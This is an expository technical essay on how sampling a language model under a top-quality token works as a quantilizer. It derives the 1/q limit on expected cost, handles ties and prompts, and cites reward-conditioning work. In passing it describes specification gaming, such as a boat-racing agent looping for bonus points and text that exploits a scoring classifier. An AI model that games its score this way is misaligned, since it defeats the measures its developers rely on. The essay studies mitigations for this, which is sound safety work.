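# Sampling under a top-quality token as quantilization of a language model's text

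## Language models, quality tokens and quantilizers

A language model can learn from text in which a special token marks the passages that score best on some quality measure. When a user starts a prompt with that token, the model's output is ideally a random draw from the best-scoring fraction of the training text. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, had already described a procedure that chooses actions this way and named it a quantilizer. Taylor proposed it as a replacement for systems that pick whatever scores highest, because those systems tend to find options that score well but are otherwise bad. In 2022, Sam Marks connected this theoretical work on AI agents to quality tokens, which came from engineers who wanted control over generated text.

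### A model as a distribution over text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. The text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nobody could list a probability for every sequence separately, so, as Keskar, McCann and colleagues set out in *CTRL* (2019), the model builds it up with the chain rule:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

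Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in the corpus. The base distribution, p(x), is the distribution of text in that corpus before any selection by score. A perfectly trained model would reproduce it.

To generate text, a program draws a first token at random according to the model's probabilities, then a second given the first, and so on. The result is a sample from the model's distribution and may not be the most likely text. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia. A good model puts most of its probability on Canberra but some on Sydney and Melbourne, so sampling will sometimes return the wrong city.

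Conditioning on a prefix means fixing the opening and sampling only what follows. This is equivalent to discarding every text that does not begin with that opening and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. If one text in a thousand opens with "Dear Sir", and a quarter of those are complaints, a perfect model given "Dear Sir" writes a complaint a quarter of the time, however rare complaints are in the corpus as a whole.

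### From control codes to quality tokens

A control token is a prefix that developers deliberately add to training text so that they can later use it to steer the model's output. CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, was trained on 140 gigabytes of text labelled with codes such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". It learned p(x|c), the distribution of text x given a code c. When prompted with "A knife", it produced a scene with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and a review of a kitchen tool under the review code. Users could also add a star rating to the review code. "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. These stars rate the product rather than the quality of the review, but a label for writing quality would work by the same mechanism.

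The technique is a little older than CTRL. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trace it to Ficler and Goldberg (2017) and Fan and colleagues (2018). They call it conditional training, which is ordinary next-token training on text with such tokens added.

A parallel approach developed in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) observes that a poor run at a task is a good example of how to obtain a poor reward. An agent can therefore learn from every run if the training data state the reward each one earned. After training, its operator asks for a high reward. The hope was that the agent would generalize to rewards larger than any in its data, though the paper acknowledges that sometimes it might not.

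*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the architecture behind modern language models. Its model reads a run as a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go" (the total reward still to come) and learns to predict the actions. The user prompts the model with a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as the agent receives it.

One of Chen and colleagues' side experiments bears directly on quality tokens. To test whether the decision transformer was in effect imitating only the best part of its data, they trained plain imitators on the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, ranked by return, a method they called percentile behavior cloning. On most tasks the decision transformer, which had trained on all the data, did about as well as the best of these imitators. On a scale where 100 is expert play, the imitator trained on the top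 10% scored 65.9 on a hopping task and 78.8 on a walking task, against 67.6 and 74.0 for the decision transformer. This is decent evidence that a model trained on good and bad data together can behave, on request, much like one trained only on a top slice, though the tasks involved simulated robots, which are very different from a corpus of text. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists several descendants of the decision transformer, which condition on demonstrations or future states as well as on returns.

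In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) brought reward conditioning back to language models, crediting the decision transformer and control codes as earlier work. They sample text from a language model, score it, sort it into equal groups by score (five in the toxicity experiments) and give each group its own token. They then train the model on all the groups and generate text using the highest group's token. When a toxicity classifier provided the scores, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52% for the original GPT-2 model to 3.5%. Quark is the closest precedent for a token marking the best fifth of text, but this result does not isolate the effect of such a token, because Quark repeats the sampling and training many times on the model's own output and also penalizes the model for diverging from the original.

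Korbak and colleagues simplified the scheme and moved it to the start of training. A classifier or rule gives each sentence or line of the corpus a numerical score. If the score reaches a threshold, a "good" token goes in front of the text; otherwise a "bad" token does. The model trains on the whole annotated corpus, and after training the user prompts it with the good token. A control token used this way is a quality token. The top share, q, is the fraction of the base distribution whose score truly reaches the threshold.

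### Quantilizers

Taylor's problem concerned agents in general. A standard idealized agent computes the expected utility of every available action and takes the best. Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose November 2015 announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of such an agent that is assigned to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The utility function leaves out things its designers care about, and a strong search will find the actions where the omission matters most.

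Real systems had already done this on a small scale. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and maximized its score by circling endlessly through one bonus item without finishing the race. Taylor related the general point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) uses the example of a paperclip factory. Over the normal range, the factory's output correlates with its usefulness to the owner, but a factory that makes an extreme number of paperclips is probably bad for its owner.

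A quantilizer optimizes less strongly than a procedure that always picks the highest-scoring option. It takes a base distribution p over options, ranks the options by a score, and samples from the top fraction q of the probability in proportion to p. An option x above the cutoff therefore gets probability p(x)/q, and the rest get zero. In Taylor's setting, the options are actions, the score is expected utility, and the base distribution might describe the actions a human would be likely to take.

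Suppose that there are only ten possible texts, A to J, with the scores and base probabilities below.

| Text | Score | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 9 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| C | 8 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 7 | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
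| G | 4 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 3 | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 1 | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps A, B and C, which together make up a tenth of the base distribution, and multiplies the probability of each by ten. Suppose A is a bad text that scores well by mistake, perhaps a reply stuffed with words that raise the classifier's score. The maximizer writes A every time, the quantilizer one time in ten, and the unselected model one time in a hundred. The quantilizer is therefore ten times as likely as the unselected model to write A, but its designer chose that factor in advance, and Taylor used it to derive a limit on expected harm.

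The cutoff can fall partway through a text's probability. With q = 0.15, texts A, B and C fill only two thirds of the top share. By the definition that Carey restates, D gets the remaining third of the probability, less than the two thirds it would get if all of its base probability counted. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches the maximizer, restricted to options that the base distribution contains.

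MIRI presents the design as a formal version of satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any option that is good enough. A known weakness of satisficing is that building a maximizer and letting it do the work is also good enough, so the rule doesn't discourage it. A quantilizer has some protection here, since it will seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution seldom does. All of this depends on a base distribution that someone has reason to trust, and Taylor's 2016 paper, from AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop, did not provide a system that samples from one. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

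### Conditioning on reward as quantilization

Marks's July 2022 post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a way to build a quantilizer. It opens by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier's "cat" output is as high as possible, the result is a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model prompted for an image captioned "cat" produces an ordinary cat, because it draws from the part of its training data that fits the request. Marks proposed making agents the second way, by training a model on human attempts at a task and then conditioning on high reward.

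"High reward" can mean several things. A fixed target, such as 100 points, gives something like a satisficer. A target set at a percentile of the rewards seen so far gives what Marks called "an implementation of a quantilizer". Weighting outcomes by exponentiated reward is more aggressive than either, because a large enough reward makes an outcome likely no matter how rare it was in the data. Marks was more nervous about the safety of this approach.

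The ten texts show how much selecting by percentile can differ from weighting by the exponential of the score. Multiplying each base probability by e raised to the text's score, then rescaling, gives text A a probability of about 24%. If A's score then rises from 10 to 20, its probability passes 99.9%. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 still produces A one time in ten, because A was already in the top share and only the ranking counts. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses a version of exponential weighting at sampling time to favor expert-level returns.

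Marks's percentile option needs a small change to match Taylor's definition. Taken literally, conditioning on the 95th-percentile reward selects only the runs that earned exactly that reward and excludes better ones. With the ten texts, it would return the same text every time. In the comments under the post, Marks described the target as rewards in the top 5% of those previously observed, which is a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Marks had in mind agents that keep learning from their own output, so the top 5% itself shifts over time.

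Later that month, Adam Jermyn made the same connection starting from quantilizers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, but doubts that the result is very useful. Without labels, the builder has to draw many samples and keep the best, which takes a lot of computation, and the quantilizer becomes more dangerous than the underlying model by about as much as it becomes more powerful. One reader answered that quantilizers should be compared with systems that are not generative models, which is the fairer test of Taylor's proposal. Marks replied that a training set with reward labels "trivializes" the construction, because the user can condition on the top 5%. Marks also granted that Jermyn's assumption of unlabelled data might be the realistic one, unless developers produce labelled data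 on purpose. Adding quality tokens to the training text is one way to do this.

Tomasz Korbak, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez linked quantilization to language models in February 2023, in a post that shares its title with their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They called conditioning on a desired outcome "highly related to quantilization" because there is no incentive to optimize further past the threshold of "good enough". In the two-token scheme, a passage that barely clears the threshold carries the same token as one that far exceeds it. The token therefore gives the model no information about which of them scored higher, and a text that exploits the classifier gains nothing from an extremely high score.

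They offered this as one of several arguments for expecting fewer serious failures from conditional training, and they asked readers to treat such conclusions as hypotheses. "Related" is also a weaker word than Marks's "implementation". Neither post derives a bound for text. Doing so would require specifying the base distribution over sentences or documents, the share of it that the quality token actually marks, and how closely a trained model follows the token.

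## From labelled text to a quantilizer

A developer who wants a quality token starts by scoring the corpus. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* scored text with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, a detector of personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a program that checks Python code against the PEP8 style guide. The first gave the probability that a sentence is toxic, and the other two gave the number of violations per character. All three were negated so that a higher score is better.

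The next step is to find the threshold t that a share q of the texts reaches. For q = 0.05 this is the 95th percentile of the scores, which the developer can estimate from a sample of the corpus. With 10,000 random texts, the share of the whole corpus that passes the estimated threshold will usually be within half a percentage point of 5%. Because q is a share of texts rather than words, the top 5% of texts will contain more than 5% of the words if long documents tend to score well. Korbak and colleagues did not fix q in advance, but trained models with several thresholds and let the chosen threshold determine q. They chose the threshold that gave the best combination of clean output and similarity to GPT-3, a far larger model.

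The developer then attaches the good and bad tokens, which are new vocabulary entries and so have no meaning before training. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without either token because this slightly improved general ability. These random omissions don't change what the good token means, since the sentences that keep it are still a representative sample of those that passed.

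During training, each token comes before its text in one sequence, so it is part of the context for every later prediction. The same is true when the user starts a prompt with the good token.

### The distribution under the good token

In the ideal case, the model's output distribution follows from these definitions alone. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. After the good token, the relevant data are the texts that carry it, so a perfectly trained model writes text x with probability p(x|good). By Bayes' rule,

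$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

With exact labels, P(good|x) is 1 if the score of x reaches t and 0 if it doesn't. P(good) is the total base probability of the texts that pass, which is q. Therefore

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \begin{cases} p(x)/q & \text{if the score of } x \text{ is at least } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the AI Safety Camp project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb (2025) applies the same argument to an agent that earns a total reward on each run, and identifies the result as a quantilizer. (The proposal gives the top share as the cumulative distribution function at the threshold, but it should be the complement, the probability of reaching the threshold.) In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats alignment more generally as conditioning of this kind,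 with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

This is the quantilizer's formula, with texts as the actions. Carey's version uses the distribution of human demonstrations as the base distribution, the explicit reward as the score, and a parameter called leniency as the top share. Carey also gives leftover probability to an action at the cutoff, but there is none here because the probabilities of the passing texts add up to exactly q, and dividing by q makes them sum to one.

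For example, a corpus might contain only eight distinct sentences, in various proportions, with a scorer that rates politeness and a top share of 0.25.

| Text | Score | Base distribution | Token | Distribution under the good token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please wait here | 9 | 10% | good | 40% |
| Just wait here | 8 | 10% | good | 40% |
| Please wait now | 7 | 5% | good | 20% |
| Please leave here | 5 | 5% | bad | 0 |
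| Please leave now | 4 | 10% | bad | 0 |
| Just wait now | 3 | 20% | bad | 0 |
| Just leave here | 2 | 10% | bad | 0 |
| Just leave now | 1 | 30% | bad | 0 |

The threshold is 7, and the three sentences that reach it become four times as likely. Their relative proportions don't change, so "Please wait here" is still twice as common as "Please wait now" under the token. "Just leave now", the most common sentence in the corpus, has probability zero under the token.

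### Ties at the threshold

Suppose the scorer also gave "Please leave here" a 7. A threshold of 7 would now mark 30% of the corpus and a threshold of 8 would mark 20%, so no threshold would mark 25%. Kolb calls conditioning on a threshold a slightly restrictive form of quantilization, and ties are a practical reason it is restrictive.

The easiest solution is to accept the larger share. The model is then an exact quantilizer with q = 0.3, and it multiplies each passing text's probability by 3.33 instead of 4. If the developer insists on 0.25, the tied texts have to share the last 5%. Carey, following Taylor, lets the quantilizer rank tied options in an arbitrary order, so one of the two sentences could take the whole remainder and the other get nothing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantilizer that needs no such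 choice. It divides the remainder among the tied options in proportion to their base probability:

$$Q_q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the score is above } t \\ \dfrac{q - P(\text{score} > t)}{P(\text{score} = t)} & \text{if the score equals } t \\ 0 & \text{if the score is below } t \end{cases}$$

Here the fraction is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.10, or one half, and each tied sentence ends up with 10%. A developer can get this result from conditional training by flipping a coin for every copy of a tied sentence in the corpus and attaching the good token if the coin lands heads. P(good|x) is then one half for those sentences, and Bayes' rule gives Turner and Tadepalli's formula.

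Ties mattered a great deal in two of Korbak and colleagues' three tasks. A sentence with no detected personal details, or a line of code with no style violations, scores zero, the highest possible score. They also set the threshold at zero, so all the clean segments tied and q was the clean share of the corpus. Under Turner and Tadepalli's rule, choosing a smaller q would not change the distribution of text under the good token. For example, if the developer put the token on a random half of the clean sentences, it would only become half as frequent. An arbitrary ranking could be harmful here, because with a small enough q it might put all the probability on a handful of clean sentences.

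Kolb points out that conditioning on the highest attainable return is the same as maximizing. Strictly speaking, this applies to both tasks, since no text can score better than a clean one. The output can still be ordinary, because very many ordinary texts are clean and the model samples clean texts in proportion to how common they are.

### Selection one token at a time

A quantilizer ranks complete texts, whereas a language model has to commit to its first word before the rest exists. Conditional training gets around this without any search. Applying Bayes' rule at each position gives

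$$p(x_i \mid \text{good}, x_{<i}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \times \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x_{\le i})}{P(\text{good} \mid x_{<i})}$$

where x_{<i} is the text before token i and x_{≤i} includes that token. Each next-token probability is multiplied by the chance that the finished text will earn a good label after that token, divided by the same chance before it. Kolb states the equivalent rule for agents, taken from an algorithm called soft Q-learning: choose each action in proportion to its base probability times the probability of success once the agent has taken it.

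The eight sentences are short enough to follow this through.

| Text so far | Next word | Base probability | Chance of a good label before | Chance of a good label after | Probability under the good token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Please | 3/10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| (none) | Just | 7/10 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 2/5 |
| Just | wait | 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Just | leave | 4/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Just wait | here | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
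| Just wait | now | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Only one in seven sentences that begin with "Just" passes, so the good token lowers the word's probability from 70% to 40%. For "Just wait here", the three multipliers are 4/7, 7/3 and 3, and their product is 4, which is 1/q. The product is the same for every passing text. Each multiplier is the probability of passing after a word divided by the probability before it, so each denominator cancels the previous numerator. This leaves only the final probability, which is 1, divided by q.

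The model's probabilities therefore contain an implicit forecast of the final label, although nobody trained it to output one. Anyone with access to the model can recover the forecast by comparing its probabilities under the two tokens. The word "Just" opens 40% of good texts and 80% of bad ones. Good texts are a quarter of the corpus, so the chance of a good label after "Just" is 0.25 × 0.4 divided by (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8), which is one in seven. An appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* considers the same problem for exponential weighting, where choosing step by step requires an estimate of the expected exponentiated reward of the whole run. The post leaves open whether a generative model can supply that estimate natively. With two labels, the estimate is an ordinary probability, which the model learns from labelled text.

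The factor of four can change when a user writes the opening. If the user supplies "Just", only one continuation in seven passes, so the model makes the passing ones seven times as likely as before. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt would keep the factor at four. If the user supplies "Please leave", no continuation passes and p(x|good) is undefined. A real model will still write something, but the derivation does not constrain what it writes.

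Kolb warns that the step-by-step rule yields the right distribution only if the agent controls everything that happens. If chance events decide part of the outcome, the rule can lead the agent to take too many or too few risks. A model that writes a whole text by itself has this control, but in a dialogue the user writes some of the text. The distribution of highly rated dialogues includes unusually cooperative user replies that the model cannot bring about.

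### Filtering, several tokens and rejection sampling

A developer can also delete every text below the threshold and train on the remainder without any tokens. The ideal model again samples from p(x)/q, so in theory filtering is equivalent to conditional training, but it leaves less data to learn from. Carey built quantilizers by filtering, training imitators on the best human runs of simulated tasks. The hopping-robot task had 3,835 recorded runs, which leaves only 38 at q = 0.01. Conditional training uses all the data, so what the model learns about grammar or facts from low-scoring text can still help it write under the good token. The two methods have measurably differed in practice.

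Filtering also repeats the surviving text if the training budget stays fixed. At q = 0.25, the model trains on each surviving text four times as often as it would have on the full corpus. Korbak and colleagues trained for multiple passes over the surviving documents. They filtered whole documents by average score but attached tokens to single sentences or lines. Their two methods therefore had different targets even in theory, so we can't attribute a gap in their results to the discarded text alone.

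Another variant uses a separate token for each quantile, as Quark did with five groups. The top token then gives a quantilizer with q = 0.2. If the program picks between the top two tokens with equal probability, it samples from the top 40%. One trained model can act as a quantilizer at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the user can choose the strength of selection after training. However, each token marks fewer texts, so the model has less data for learning what each token means.

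Rejection sampling needs no labels in the training data. The program draws texts from an ordinary model, scores each one, and returns the first that reaches the threshold. If the model reproduces the base distribution, the program returns each text that reaches the threshold with probability exactly p(x)/q. This takes 1/q draws on average, which is 4 at q = 0.25, 20 at q = 0.05 and 1,000 at q = 0.001. The scorer has to run on every draw, so no text below the threshold gets through. A quality token needs one draw and no scorer at generation time, and Korbak and colleagues note that developers can score the corpus once and use the scores in many training runs. However, an imperfect model can still write low-scoring text under the good token, and the procedure has no step to catch it.

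The method in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* draws 1/q texts and keeps the best, which only approximates a quantilizer. With the eight sentences and four draws, the best of the four is "Please wait here" 34% of the time, "Just wait here" 25% and "Please wait now" 9%. In the remaining 32%, all four draws fall below the threshold, and the program returns a sentence that a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would never produce.

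### Conditions for an exact quantilizer

Sampling under the good token matches a quantilizer exactly when four conditions hold:

1. The labels are exact. Every text that reaches the threshold counts as good and no other text does. The score itself can be a bad measure of quality, in which case the model is an exact quantilizer for a bad score.
2. The model fits the labelled text perfectly. Carey names two reasons why a trained quantilizer will fall short: it learns from a finite sample of the base distribution, and it only approximates its target. Related models give some cause for concern, since *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports that many policies trained to follow a requested reward do not reliably change their behavior when the request changes.
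3. The program samples plainly, drawing each token with the probability the model assigns to it. For most of their tests, Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.
4. Each text has one label, and the label covers all of it. Korbak and colleagues labelled every sentence or line separately, then started generation from a single good token. For toxicity and personal details they blocked the model from producing any more control tokens. For code they let it write a good token before each new line and removed these tokens afterwards.

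## The limit on expected cost

With exact labels, the good token makes no text more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the training corpus. A limit on harm follows in one line. Let c(x) be the cost of text x, by any measure of harm that is never negative. Then

$$E_{\text{good}}[c] = \sum_{x:\ \text{score} \ge t} \frac{p(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x} p(x)\,c(x) = \frac{E_p[c]}{q}$$

E_p[c] is the base cost, the average cost of a text drawn from the base distribution, and E_good[c] is the average cost under the good token. The sum on the right contains every term in the sum on the left, plus nonnegative terms for the texts that missed the threshold. This is Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers, applied to text. When MIRI announced the guarantee, it gave the limit as 10 times the base cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

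The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures or require anyone to be able to compute c. The limit therefore covers harms the developer never thought of and holds even if the classifier gives its highest scores to dangerous text.

Suppose one text in 100,000 in the corpus contains instructions that would injure a reader who followed them. Let the cost be 1 for those texts and 0 for all others, so the expected cost is the probability of writing one. With q = 0.05, that probability is at most 20 in 100,000 under the token. A million samples from the base distribution would contain about 10 such texts, and a million under the token would contain at most 200 on average. The limit is still the base cost divided by q when some harms are worse than others. If each of these texts does $10,000 of damage, the base cost is 10 cents per text and the limit is $2.

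The limit is no help for common harms. If one text in ten contains a factual error, the calculation gives a limit of 2 on the probability of an error, but a probability can never exceed 1.

### How much the cost actually changes

The factor of 1/q is a worst case. The exact multiplier depends on f, the share of all base cost that falls on texts with the good label:

$$\frac{E_{\text{good}}[c]}{E_p[c]} = \frac{f}{q}, \qquad f = \frac{\sum_{x:\ \text{score} \ge t} p(x)\,c(x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)}$$

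For the harm with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and q = 0.05, this gives:

| Share of base cost on labelled text (f) | Multiplier | Rate under the good token |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

The expected cost reaches the limit only if every harmful text in the corpus passes the threshold. If harm is unrelated to the score, f equals q and the token doesn't change the expected cost. Selection lowers the cost whenever f is below q, that is, when the labelled texts are less harmful on average than the corpus.

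The eight sentences about waiting and leaving show that the token can raise or lower the expected cost. The three that pass at q = 0.25 are all requests to wait. Suppose waiting has a cost of one hour. Sentences with "wait" make up 45% of the corpus, so the base expected cost is 0.45 hours. The labelled ones account for 25 of those 45 percentage points, so f is 5/9, the multiplier is about 2.2, and the expected cost under the token is one hour. If leaving has a cost of one hour instead, the expected cost falls from 0.55 hours to zero.

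Each kind of harm has its own f, so one token can reduce some harms and increase others. A score for good prose would probably exclude most spam and drunken abuse, but a carefully edited investment fraud might easily pass. The risk of increasing a harm is much smaller when a developer only wants to exclude the worst text. If the token marks all of the 95% of a corpus that counts as clean, then q = 0.95, and no harm can become more than about 5% more frequent.

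In principle, a developer can estimate f for a known harm by checking what fraction of the harmful texts carry the token. If the harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 texts, a reviewer would have to read about a million texts to find ten harmful ones. If five of the ten carried the token, the true f could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the multiplier anywhere from 4 to 16. For much rarer harms, or harms that nobody knows how to recognise, the developer can rely only on the limit.

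The same algebra also limits benefits. If a brilliant proof appears once in a billion texts, then at q = 0.05 sampling under the token produces one at most once in 50 million texts.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved two optimality results, which Carey restates. One concerns the density ratio, which is how many times as likely a text is under the sampler as under the base distribution. If a sampling rule keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost, then every density ratio must be at most 1/q.

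To see why, suppose a rule writes some text a with a probability greater than p(a)/q. Let the cost be 1 for a and 0 for every other text. The base cost is then p(a), and the rule's expected cost is greater than p(a)/q, which exceeds the limit of 1/q times the base cost. In general, a rule's worst-case expected cost is the base cost times its largest density ratio, because all the cost might come from the text whose probability the rule raised by the largest factor. A rule that can write texts with zero probability in the base distribution has no such limit.

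This is why a quantilizer has to choose at random. A rule that always writes the same text x has a density ratio of 1/p(x), which is huge even for an ordinary paragraph. For a hundred tokens with a probability of one in ten each, the ratio is 10^100. A common compromise is for an agent to add a bonus for high base probability to the score and pick the option with the best total. Carey notes that this has the same weakness, because the agent still tends to settle on one fixed option.

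Under a cap of 1/q on the density ratio, taking the top share gives the highest expected score. The cap limits the probability of each text x to p(x)/q. Taking the top share gives the highest-scoring text its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. Under any other distribution, some text would have less than its maximum while a lower-scoring one had some probability, and moving probability from the lower to the higher would raise the expected score.

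The ten texts from the first section, with scores from 1 to 10, show the trade-off. For the last two columns of the table, we assume that the score leaves out a hidden cost, in the same units, which averages 0.1 or 0.3 per text in the base distribution. The guaranteed value is the expected score minus the worst-case hidden cost.

| Rule | Expected score | Largest density ratio | Guaranteed value, hidden cost 0.1 | Guaranteed value, hidden cost 0.3 |
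|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 4.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 7.8 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 8.6 | 10 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Exponential weighting | 8.4 | 24 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 100 | 0 | −20 |

Exponential weighting scores slightly lower than the quantilizer with q = 0.1 and has more than twice its largest density ratio, so it is worse on both measures. The best q depends on the hidden cost. The guarantee is highest with q = 0.1 when the hidden cost is 0.1, and with q = 0.2 when it is 0.3. Carey notes that, in general, if the score barely varies, there is little to gain from selection and the agent should copy the base distribution. In practice the developer doesn't know the hidden cost and so can't use the table to choose q, but the table shows why a smaller q isn't automatically better.

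Both results assume that the developer knows nothing about where the harm lies. A developer who suspects that the highest score is a mistake can exclude text A and fill the remaining share from D. The sampler then writes B 40% of the time, C 50% and D 10%. Its largest density ratio is still 10, so the same limit on expected cost holds. The expected score falls only from 8.6 to 8.3, which is worth accepting if A really is the bad text.

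### What a prompt does to the limit

A prompt changes the factor, as it did when the user supplied "Just" in the eight-sentence corpus. If a fraction r of the prompt's continuations, weighted by their base probability, would get the good label, the token makes each of them 1/r times as likely. The same proof works with r in place of q and the average cost of ordinary continuations of that prompt as the base cost.

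When the developer uses one threshold for the whole corpus, r varies from prompt to prompt. If 0.1% of a prompt's continuations qualify, the factor is 1,000, whatever the value of q. If all of them qualify, the factor is 1 and the token has no effect.

These larger factors don't contradict the original limit. Write u for the prompt and y for the continuation. For any passing text,

$$\frac{p(u, y \mid \text{good})}{p(u, y)} = \frac{p(u \mid \text{good})}{p(u)} \times \frac{p(y \mid u, \text{good})}{p(y \mid u)} = \frac{r}{q} \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{1}{q}$$

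With q = 0.05 and r = 0.001, a model writing freely under the token would produce that opening 1/50 as often as the corpus does, and would then make each passing continuation 1,000 times as likely. Together, these factors make each passing text with that opening 20 times as likely as in the corpus. If a user types the opening, only the factor of 1,000 applies.

Suppose half the corpus is edited articles, of which 9.9% pass, and half is forum posts, of which 0.1% pass, so q is 0.05 overall. Suppose also that one continuation in 100,000 is harmful in each half. Under the token, the limit on the rate of harmful continuations is about 1 in 9,900 when the prompt is the start of an article and 1 in 100 when it is the start of a forum post. If users supply both kinds of prompt equally often, the average limit is about 1 in 200, which is 25 times the limit of 1 in 5,000 calculated from q. The actual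 rate for forum posts would come near its limit only if nearly all the harmful posts were among the few that passed, but knowing q alone does not rule this out.

Separate thresholds for each prompt would solve this, but they are hard to set from the corpus alone, because a long opening usually occurs only once, so its continuation has no others to be ranked against. The developer could use a cruder version, marking the top 5% of articles and the top 5% of forum posts separately, which restores a factor of 20 within each group. But the good token would then indicate a lower standard after the start of a forum post, because it marks the best posts in a group that is generally poor.

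A prompt selects text even without a quality token. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggests modelling language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. That q is extremely small, so Carey considers any guarantee very weak. A prompt with a probability of one in a billion allows an expected cost up to a billion times that of human writing as a whole, and adding a quality token raises this factor to a billion divided by r. For someone deciding whether to add the token to an existing system, the useful comparison is between the same prompt with and without it, where the factor is 1/r. This factor limits only the increase in expected cost, and the continuations may be unsafe even without the token. If a user opens with half a threatening letter, for example, the base distribution for that prompt consists mostly of threats.

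### Hidden benefits, rare disasters and readers

The one-line proof fails if c can be negative, which would mean that some texts do good that the score doesn't measure. Carey writes the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden value, and assumes that the average hidden loss in the base distribution is at most some known amount. If the hidden value is never positive, the quantilizer has the best possible guarantee. If hidden losses have a fixed maximum size but hidden gains don't, picking the action with the highest score is safe enough, because the hidden loss can't exceed that maximum. If both losses and gains can be arbitrarily large, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee.

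Large benefits can cancel large harms in the average. Suppose one text in 1,000 does hidden good worth 1,000 units and another one in 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm, so that together they contribute zero to the average. If all other texts have no hidden value, the base average is zero. A token with q = 0.05 that keeps all the harmful texts and none of the beneficial ones lowers the average to −20. If the benefit and the harm were each a million units, the base average would still be zero, but the average under the token would be −20,000. The base average therefore puts no limit on the loss.

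Counting harms and benefits separately recovers part of the guarantee. Let H be the average harm per text in the base distribution, before subtracting any benefits. The average harm under the token is at most H/q, and the benefit can't fall below zero, so the net hidden value is at least −H/q. The developer then needs to trust an estimate of H, which requires more than trusting that the corpus does no net damage.

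How serious this is depends on the task. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An agent acting in the world over decades might well face this problem, because small choices can have enormous consequences. Large hidden benefits seem less common in a single paragraph of text, though they do exist. For example, a plainly written warning about a drug interaction might fail a test of prose style. A model sampling under the token would then write fewer such warnings, which could leave readers worse off even though the limit on harm still held.

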